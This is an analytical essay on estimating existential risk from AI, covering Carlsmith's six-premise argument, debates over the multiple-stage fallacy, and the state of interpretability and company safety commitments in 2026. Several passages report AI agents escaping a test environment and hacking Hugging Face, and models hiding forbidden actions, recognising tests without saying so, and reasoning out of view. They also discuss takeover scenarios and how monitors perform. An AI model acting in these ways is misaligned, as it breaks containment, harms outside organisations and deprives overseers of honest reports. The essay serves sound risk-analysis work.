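The table shows where the two sides disagree, which their overall estimates alone would not. The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. For the last three, their product is 0.5%, about a fiftieth of Carlsmith's 25%. The largest gap was over whether harmful AI could go on to take power from everyone. The sixth premise is partly a question of ethics, but if the superforecasters had accepted Carlsmith's 95% for it, their product would still have been only 0.5%.

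The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their median estimates for the steps. Medians can produce such a gap even when nobody has made a mistake, so it may not be a case of the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose three forecasters answer two questions. One says 0.9 and 0.3, another says 0.3 and 0.9, and the third says 0.3 and 0.3. The median answer to each question is 0.3, so the product of the medians is 0.09. But the forecasters' own products are 0.27, 0.27 and 0.09, and the median of those is 0.27.

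In the first round, the gap went the other way. The median estimates for the six steps were 67.5%, 85%, 50%, 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%, which multiply to 0.9%, while the median overall estimate was 0.3%. So we can't tell from the medians whether splitting the question made people's estimates too low.

Individual answers are a better guide. In the first round, more than half of the 21 superforecasters gave an overall estimate that roughly matched the product of their own six answers. Most of them probably multiplied to get it, so the match is not an independent check. A few clearly used another method. One gave 5% overall when the product was about 0.007%, and another gave 15% when it was 0.4%. A third gave 12%, which was below the product of 16%.

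The superforecasters also answered separate questions with longer time limits. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, losing control of it would drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its future by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their estimate for Carlsmith's argument.

The 2.4% estimate covers 130 more years and counts any catastrophe from losing control of AGI, whether or not all of Carlsmith's premises hold. On the other hand, the superforecasters thought AGI only half as likely to exist by 2070 as the systems in Carlsmith's first premise, so they must have set a higher bar for AGI. A fairer comparison assumes in both cases that the technology arrives. The chance of catastrophe is then 1% / 80%, or about 1.3%, by 2070 on Carlsmith's argument, against 6% by 2200 on the separate question. The extra years could explain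 much of the difference, and we can't tell from these numbers how much the fallacy explains.

### What reviewers said about the fallacy

In its survey, Good Judgment directly asked the superforecasters whether they would have given a different answer without multiplying. Some of Carlsmith's other reviewers had already raised the issue. In the discussion below *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, was surprised that his answers implied only 0.4%, when he would have expected a couple of percent. He thought the number of steps might have biased the result downwards. Kokotajlo's answers multiplied to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65%, partly because of the fallacy. Nate Soares, whose estimate was above 77%, shared this worry and also objected that survival is what needs many things to go right.

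The forecaster Eli Lifland's answers show how much missing routes can matter. His probabilities for the six steps in Carlsmith's argument multiply to 30%, but he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by any route involving AI at 35–40%. The other routes raised his estimate by between a sixth and a third.

Carlsmith soon decided that his 5% estimate of catastrophe was too low. Hickman recounts that Carlsmith saw the problem when he compared it with his first premise, a 65% chance of dangerous systems. Together, the two figures imply about a 92% chance of avoiding catastrophe if such systems appeared. Carlsmith did not expect to feel that confident when facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. Anyone can test a plan the same way by dividing the final figure by the chance of the early steps and asking whether they would believe the result once those steps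 had happened.

Most people who estimated an outcome's probability both directly and by multiplying the probabilities of its steps got a higher figure from the direct estimate. But the direct estimate could be wrong, since the gamblers Bar-Hillel studied overrated outcomes with many parts when they judged them as a whole. Carlsmith grants that multiplying stages may cause errors, but has also warned that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things it requires.

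Looking for a different sign of trouble, one blogger converted the reviewers' probabilities to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance for divided by the chance against) and found that most of the correlations between premises were positive. This means that a reviewer who gave a high answer to one premise tended to give high answers to others. The blogger attributes this to general beliefs that affect several answers at once, such as an expectation that technology advances in sudden jumps. Such a belief is hard to set aside when imagining that the early steps have happened.

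The idea is plausible, but the blogger warned readers to put almost no trust in the correlations. They come from about a dozen people, but the blogger left one out, and another had used different steps. Six premises give fifteen correlations, but these are not fifteen separate pieces of evidence because they all come from the same few people. Differences between people also can't show that any one reviewer conditioned badly, since a consistent optimist and a consistent pessimist would produce positive correlations even if both had conditioned perfectly.

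### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

The most ambitious use of the method on AI progress is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, which they entered in a contest that Open Philanthropy ran. By "transformative AGI" they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This includes physical work, so it is a much higher bar than AI that beats people at most things on a computer. They multiplied ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it:

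| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
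| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

They knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and tried to avoid it by using conditional probabilities. They also argued that reaching even 10% would take probabilities that feel unreasonably high. But the ten steps would only need to average about 0.79 each, compared with about 0.58 in their estimate (both are geometric means). That is not obviously unreasonable, and Yudkowsky's point is that correct probabilities often feel too high.

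Critics on an online forum also asked whether the 60% for algorithms already allowed for the difficulty of making them run at a practical speed. If it did, the later steps would count some of the same obstacles twice. Another question was whether the estimates allowed for AI's help in achieving the steps. The authors replied that AGI can't help to build the chips needed to train it. They had tried to allow for help from its predecessors, such as better specialised AI or AGI that was still too expensive to use widely.

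Another critic tried to refute the whole approach by supposing that a skilled forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first of six steps, and chances of 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the rest. Multiplying these gives only an 8% chance of not underestimating any step. But this argument too multiplies six guesses, and it treats their errors as independent. The critic also assumes that underestimating one step makes the overall estimate too low, when overestimating another could cancel that out.

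By late 2026, the steps about software look much more likely than they did in 2023. AI systems often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved famous conjectures in mathematics. They are also speeding up AI research. METR, which tests AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the work. That help could make several of the steps more likely at once.

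Chip production is growing quickly too. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had doubled its quarterly revenue in a year to $115.8 billion. The step about cost is harder to judge, because no system yet does nearly all valuable work and so nobody knows what one would cost per hour. The step about robots is harder still, since success at programming and mathematics is only indirect evidence about machines that can cook, build and repair things. None of the five kinds of derailment has stopped progress so far. The paper put the chance of avoiding all five until 2043 at 38%. If the danger is spread evenly over the period, the chance of avoiding them from now until 2043 is about 45%.

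The result is very sensitive to changes like these. Suppose, as an illustration, that someone today puts the first two steps at 0.9 each, cost at 0.5, robots at the original 0.6, chips and power at 0.7, and avoiding all five derailments at 0.45. None of these numbers is close to certainty, but they multiply to 7.7%, about nineteen times the original figure.

Other forecasters were less pessimistic even in 2023. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave a 12% chance that AGI would exist by 2043, though they did not require it to be as cheap as human labour. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform top professionals in every job that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. They answered in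 April and May, before most of the year's mathematical proofs. Many forecasters still doubted that AI would do this by 2043, but a median of 2047 leaves far more than a 1% chance that it will.

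## Is it survival or catastrophe that needs many things to go right?

Carlsmith's six premises list what has to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Someone else could list what has to happen for humanity to survive, and the choice of list can greatly change the estimated risk. With six independent events that each have a 50% chance, the chance of catastrophe is about 1.6% if catastrophe needs all six, but about 98.4% if survival needs all six.

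Soares (2021) raised this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, arguing that the multiple-stage fallacy makes whichever outcome has the list of requirements look unlikely. Carlsmith had also reversed his argument to give reasons for expecting survival, but this version listed several ways to survive, any one of which was enough, so the probability of catastrophe stayed at about 5%.

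Soares wanted Carlsmith to consider a list of things that survival requires, such as at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that handles alignment competently. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

### The same risk written both ways

Logic can't determine which list is right. "A and B" is false whenever either is false, so any list of requirements for catastrophe is also a list of ways to survive. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, which uses Carlsmith and Soares as its two examples, points out that a real disaster may need either both A and B or C alone.

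A formula in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) combines the two kinds of model:

P(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

Here p1 is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p2 the chance that it then takes over, p3 the chance that it is misaligned, and p4 the chance that an aligned AI still resists correction. The formula can be rewritten as p1 × p2 × (1 − (1 − p3) × (1 − p4)). Doom requires AI both to arrive and to take over, but once it has taken over, survival requires it to be both aligned and correctable. A sceptic can emphasize the first half and a pessimist the second, even if they agree on all four probabilities.

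Sceptics have long argued that catastrophe needs a chain of events. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes critics who said that an AI would have to escape, become powerful enough to take over, and do so quickly without being noticed. Sotala replied that catastrophe has several possible routes, and people would have to block them all. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) uses the chain argument to criticize two recent predictions of disaster. In *The bullseye framework* (2023), the blogger titotal argues that an AI must both want to defeat humanity and be able to, and that debates often cover only whether it would want to.

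Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims do need many things to happen, such as a prediction that somebody will win the lottery and soon afterward be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. The task is to find out how many requirements a claim has, and he doubted that survival needs all three of Soares's. For instance, people might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. If humanity has a 0.9 chance of surviving when all three requirements hold and a 0.3 chance otherwise, its overall chance is (0.225 × 0.9) + (0.775 × 0.3), or about 44%, nearly twice Soares's figure.

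To defend his list, Soares would have to show that each failure is probably fatal even when the other two things go well. He would need to argue, for example, that 15 years is too short even for competent researchers with a fairly easy problem. The case that catastrophe can happen in any of three ways therefore depends on three separate arguments all being right.

It also helps to make both kinds of list. The four ways of surviving that Grossi discussed come from *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. They want sceptics to explain how humanity will survive instead of only criticising stories about its destruction. They argue that ruling out a significant risk requires unreasonable confidence. For example, if there is a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI is built, keeping the total risk below 5% requires more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight then succeeds.

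Leonard Dung, in a commentary on their paper, notes that someone who lists the ways humanity could survive will probably miss some, such as many rival AIs keeping one another in check, and so overestimate the risk. Listing the ways humanity could be destroyed will probably lead to an underestimate for the same reason. Dung therefore treats the first estimate as an upper bound on the risk and the second as a lower bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

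These limits are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. If each of the four ways of surviving has a 10% chance instead of Grossi's 50%, the upper limit on the chance of catastrophe rises from 6.25% to 66%. Soares's list sets neither an upper nor a lower limit, because it may omit other requirements for survival as well as ways to survive without meeting the listed ones.

### Soares's longer list

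Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, set out his own view more fully. He puts the chance of ruin from misaligned AI within our lifetimes above 90%, and thinks that three broad things must go right to avoid it:

- **The state of the world.** There must be some way of using early AGI that stops anyone else from destroying the world, and a leading developer must know of it and accept it. That developer also needs time, so either it is years ahead or every capable rival is cautious. Governments must not get in the way.
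- **Technical alignment.** Alignment researchers must have a central role in building AGI. They must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and do much of the work before there is an AGI to study.
- **The organisations.** The first teams to build AGI must care about alignment in the right way. Their managers must be able to tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure, and notice warning signs. The teams must not split up or leak the technology.

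Soares calls this a toy model. He accepts that a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination or badly run teams, and that people might avoid the problem altogether, for instance by emulating human brains before anyone builds AGI. The items on the list also vary in difficulty, and one critic thought that some had more or less been achieved already, such as having people who work on alignment and influence how companies build AI.

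The list omits an important premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. In a comment on the post, titotal objected that Soares takes this almost for granted. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is a low bar. AlphaGo Zero, an AI that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, surpassed 2,500 years of human study in about 72 hours. Bensinger calls this a strong hint rather than a proof. Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, but taking over the world might require slow physical experiments, or the cooperation of people who could refuse.

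### How competent is humanity?

Soares concedes that his items all depend on humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. He says that no matter how many problems he lists, his estimate can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

Soares still puts the chance of catastrophe above 90% because he thinks humanity is unlikely to be competent. His main evidence is the US government's response to COVID-19, including a ban on private testing early in the pandemic. Suppose, as an illustration, that humanity has an 8% chance of being competent, and that each of the three broad things has a 90% chance of going right if humanity is competent and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance of survival is then about 6.6%, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from the possibility that humanity is competent. Raising the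 chance of competence to 40% raises the chance of survival to about 30%. Soares's pessimism thus depends much more on his judgment of humanity's competence than on the length of his list.

One test of competence is how people respond to a warning shot, an alarming but survivable AI failure. In 2021 Soares predicted that civilization would "squander it completely", since it had not even banned risky research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith pointed to the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He imagined a rogue AI that killed 50 million people before it was stopped, and expected research bans and intense international cooperation to follow. Soares agreed that such a disaster might be enough, but thought it unlikely that an AI could kill that many people but not everyone.

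In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September, Fortune (2026) reported that anxiety about AI had reached an all-time high. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported that about 1,337 people at the leading Western AI companies had asked the US government to help pace AI progress.

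Politicians seemed less moved. When a reporter asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the hack had come up during his visit to Congress, he said, "Not really" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI #179 Part 2*). The Washington Times (2026) reports that Coxon thought the incidents had made agreements between American companies to slow down more viable, but that he thought the US was not on track to prevent a global race.

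Contrary to Soares's prediction, people did not ignore the warning, but worry and petitions are not yet a competent response. Carlsmith's prediction remains untested because it was about a far worse disaster.

### Surviving once or staying safe

In his review of Carlsmith's report, Eli Lifland gave another reason why he thought its framing lowered people's estimates. When people ask whether AI will disempower humanity, they tend to picture one system or group of systems and ask whether it will succeed. Lifland would rather ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody will deploy an AI that could disempower humanity. Players of strategy board games similarly aim for a position from which they will probably win.

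Lifland's final goal is a world full of aligned AI, with almost no chance of a misaligned one taking over. An intermediate goal might be a world where the main developers have agreed to slow down, weaker AIs help catch dangerous ones, and alignment research is moving quickly. Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of an ideal future would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing aligned AI. But he agreed that whether the world can reach a state where nobody deploys misaligned AI is an important question.

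The difference matters most if the danger lasts. With a constant 3% risk of catastrophe a year, the total risk is 26% over ten years and 78% over fifty. If the yearly risk instead starts at 3% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 6%. Carlsmith's framing can account for this, but only if people count every system and every year.

A writer using the name NickGabs has a calculation that does count them. NickGabs thinks arguing over "and" and "or" is mostly unhelpful, since anyone can describe any event either way. But if people argue about it anyway, NickGabs would treat catastrophe from any one AGI project as needing several things to happen, and catastrophe overall as needing only one project to go wrong.

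For the first project, NickGabs roughly guesses a 0.35 chance that the AGI pursues goals in a way that would give it reason to take over if it were misaligned, a 0.25 chance that its developers then fail to align it, a 0.75 chance that it gets access to real-world resources, and a 0.8 chance that it is powerful enough to cause catastrophe. These multiply to 5.25%. Much gloomier guesses of 0.65, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.95 give 45%, so even then humanity would probably survive the first AGI.

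NickGabs puts the risk over all projects at about 25%. Five or six independent projects with a 5.25% risk each would produce that total, and twenty would produce 66%. NickGabs expects many more projects than five or six, but also expects the risk from each to fall as developers gain experience and use aligned AIs to help them. The projects' outcomes are also linked, which lowers the chance that at least one goes wrong. On this view, the most valuable safety methods are those that keep working on stronger models, and limiting how many organisations can build AGI is important.

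### A plan or a playbook

Soares disagrees with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, about what happens if nobody makes a special effort. Karnofsky says people need a plan when they will almost certainly fail by default and must achieve several unusual things to succeed, as they do when starting a company. He doesn't think AI is like that. He sees a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups that worry about it grow no larger and discover nothing surprising, though he says this chance is "obviously not good enough".

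He therefore prefers a playbook, meaning a set of measures that each improve the odds whether or not the others work. His four measures are alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and better security against theft. If the world has a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe without these measures, and each one removes a fifth of the remaining risk, all four raise the chance to 80%. Losing one lowers it only to 74%.

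Soares would reject both assumptions. If failure is the default, and slightly better standards or security don't change that, the measures may achieve almost nothing unless several succeed together. Karnofsky is optimistic mainly because roughly human-level AI might be easy to align, and careful developers could then use it to help contain careless ones. He admits that alignment might instead be "fiendishly hard". His wife is president of Anthropic and held large stakes in it and OpenAI, which he disclosed as a conflict of interest. The conflict bears most directly on his case for a careful AI company.

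### When is a mistake final?

Survival needs everything to go right only if people can't recover from what goes wrong. Yudkowsky argues that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, accepts that some mistakes would be final but doesn't think this alone makes them likely. For example, a new bottle of water almost certainly doesn't contain a deadly poison, even though anyone who drank from one that did couldn't learn from the mistake.

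People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising where mistakes do less harm. Carlsmith thinks much of the worry comes from the idea that practice won't work with AI, perhaps because a misaligned AI would behave well until it could win. He adds that uncertainty about a danger doesn't always mean people must do something clever to avoid it. If AIs trained in the usual way don't plot against their developers, deploying one could be safe even if nobody knew that beforehand.

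Carlsmith counts a mistake as potentially final once AIs could take over if they tried. He describes four versions of that situation:

| Who could take over | How hard the situation is to prevent |
|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Perhaps avoidable, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with any single AI |
| Several AIs working together | Harder, because people may rely on some AIs to restrain others, though limits on communication could help |
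| Many AIs seizing power separately within a short time | Harder still, because they don't need to communicate |
| Many AIs seizing power separately over a long time | Easier than the short version, because people have time to notice and correct each attempt |

He thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over. But if companies keep building and deploying stronger agents, he expects that some group of them will eventually be able to take over together. From then on, survival depends on what those AIs choose to do. Takeover would still require every AI in the group to try, which is a demanding condition unless they were trained similarly or one attempt sets off the others.

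The chance of survival depends heavily on how reliably people correct mistakes. Suppose that ten dangerous mistakes will occur before the world reaches a lasting safe state, and that any one of them is fatal if uncorrected. If people have a 90% chance of correcting each mistake, independently of the others, humanity has a 35% chance of survival. If they have a 99% chance of correcting each one, humanity's chance of survival is 90%.

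In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris (2025), who runs Redwood Research, largely accepts that superintelligence built with current methods in a world like today's would be disastrous. But he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a weak point. By the time anyone builds superintelligence, people may have spent years working with powerful AI and watching it misbehave, which he thinks will give them many chances to reduce the risk. One reader compared his hope to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. Shlegeris doesn't claim that survival is assured, and says developers should have to show that the risk of extinction is extremely low.

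The answer also depends on the kind of catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a disaster leads to extinction only if it spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and people can neither hold out nor recover. Each step needs its own evidence, though there may be other routes to extinction. Humans could also permanently lose control without any disaster, if institutions gradually handed decisions to AI until people had no realistic way to take them back. People would have many chances to correct course during that process, but they might not see a reason to.

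The hack of Hugging Face is evidence on both main points in dispute. A leading company under ordinary commercial pressure had built agents that attacked an outside organisation, which counts against assuming that things will go well by default. But people discovered the attack and could respond to it, so mistakes with AI at that level are not yet final. Catastrophe from any one such system still seems to need several more things to go wrong. Over a long series of stronger systems, survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, unless people's ability to correct mistakes improves faster than the mistakes become more dangerous.

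## How well are interpretability, company restraint and international coordination holding up?

In late 2026, none of the three conditions looks secure. Interpretability researchers have built tools that companies already use, but leading teams have turned away from the goal of understanding a whole model. Anthropic once promised to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. It now promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are taking similar care. The United States has further restricted China's access to AI chips, which may help the United States win an AI race but does not stop the two countries from racing. Restraint and coordination will probably succeed or fail together, while interpretability's connection to them is much less clear.

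### Interpretability

Interpretability would be mature enough for most plans if investigators could find a hidden aim in a leading model without knowing what to look for, say how often they would miss one, and finish the search before the company put the model to serious use.

The best recent evidence of progress in interpretability comes from a tool that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. The first receives an activation, a long list of numbers that represents part of what the model is computing, and writes a description of it. The second is trained to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards a close match, so a description that leaves out something important should score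 worse.

Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model took a situation to be a test without saying so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. Such cases matter because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. In another experiment, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than the comparison agents, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment.

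This is progress on finding hidden aims, but it gives little evidence of how often investigators would miss one. Researchers who plant an aim can check whether the tool finds it. If an aim arose by accident and the tool missed it, they might not notice. The training also rewards only how closely the numbers match, not whether the description is true, so a fluent description can be wrong.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to try to break a network down into understandable parts and describe how they work together. It now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text looks more manageable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team does not think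 they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A monitor can be useful without being good enough to rely on. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and seriously misbehave in ten of them. A monitor that catches 90% of the misbehaviour and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other tasks will catch nine cases a day and miss one. It will also raise about a thousand false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. The monitor is well worth having if people can investigate the alarms and something else limits the damage from the case it misses.

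Priorities have changed partly in response to events. Lindsey says that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators, Lindsey says, need to know what the models were "thinking". Frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on whether AGI goes well, with experiments to measure progress. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the speaker says one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. The two teams' decisions are therefore not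 fully independent evidence, but they still make it less likely that researchers will completely understand leading models within the few years that most plans allow.

Findings about individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, are a reason for more optimism. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Their best-known example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If this packing is arbitrary, looking at neurons directly reveals little, and researchers have to train a second model to untangle the concepts.

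Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who helped to establish that view, now thinks the field misread the evidence. Cammarata argues that the famous neuron responded to a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. A neuron can also come to detect more than it did at first. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* gives the example of a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

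In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related functions, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In November 2026, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

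Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak a response to include. *Media Monitor* also reports sceptical reactions from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

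Both percentages could be right, because they measure different things. Someone can know what makes each neuron respond without knowing how huge numbers of them combine to produce a decision, and a hidden aim would probably depend on the combination. The findings give researchers a better starting point, which makes it more likely that interpretability will mature eventually, but they are weaker evidence that it will mature in time.

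### Company restraint

Outsiders would have good evidence that company restraint is holding up if they could confirm that companies were delaying models or spending money on safety that they could have spent on getting ahead. Promises are weaker evidence because a company can make one years before keeping it requires any sacrifice.

Anthropic made such a promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If its models reached certain levels of capability, it would introduce stricter safeguards, and it would pause development and deployment if it could not do so in time. It dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of three problems:

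- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time such studies finish, stronger models are available.
- **Politics.** Governments have come to put more weight on competitiveness and growth, and safety has gained little traction at the federal level in the US.
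- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need government help.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise because it expected competitive pressure, before it was forced to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

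The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. In their view, the main change is that Anthropic now starts with weaker future safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started with strict ones that it could lower if rivals did not match them. It has not lowered the safeguards already in place.

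In the February policy, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

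Neither situation will be easy to establish while companies can keep their best models private. The second depends on every competitor, so a single careless or secretive one is enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic could still choose to delay in other circumstances, but rivals and governments cannot count on that. It had also revised the policy three more times by 26 May, according to its own list of versions. A policy that Anthropic can rewrite this often gives others little assurance, even if every revision improves it.

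Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic's, and worry that some will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs without adding anything in return. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. This may well be true, but it is also convenient for companies that would rather not slow down. Williams and Freund say Anthropic's own logic implies that it should be pushing harder for regulation.

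Some evidence favours Anthropic. It now publishes reports on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, along with its reasons for going ahead. It also sets public, non-binding safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished one in October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do the same. This shows that Anthropic can keep to a safety goal without a binding promise, but not that it would accept a costly delay.

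Meanwhile, Anthropic's models are improving faster. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks is now roughly twice as fast, but Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The central figure rests largely on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, which has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, it got 1.4. METR guesses that AI's help accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

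A company can be showing restraint even as its progress speeds up. Suppose AI could help a company progress three times as fast as before, but the company puts more of its resources into safety and progresses only twice as fast. It has given up a third of its possible speed. Outsiders can detect this only if they know how the company divides its resources. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project before METR reached a conclusion.

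METR was still working when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote Amodei urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". This fits Anthropic's position that everyone should slow down but that it should not slow down alone. Under that position, the company can sincerely support a slowdown and keep accelerating until one happens.

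Anthropic may already have reached the point where its policy is meant to matter most. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Under the February policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to security projects, better records of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports. It requires a delay only if one of the two situations involving competitors applies.

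An agreement between companies could solve the problem that Anthropic describes, but it might be illegal under US antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies can discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders broke the law by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

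The lawsuit's allegations are unproven, but they give company lawyers a reason to advise against talks with competitors. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could make talks about testing and incidents legally safer. An agreement to slow down would carry more legal risk, so companies might need a government to order the slowdown instead.

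### International coordination

International coordination would be working if the US and China had agreed on specific limits, could verify each other's compliance, and kept to the limits even when breaking them would bring an advantage. General statements do not meet this standard. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was sensible, but it did not limit AI development or give either country a way to check on the other.

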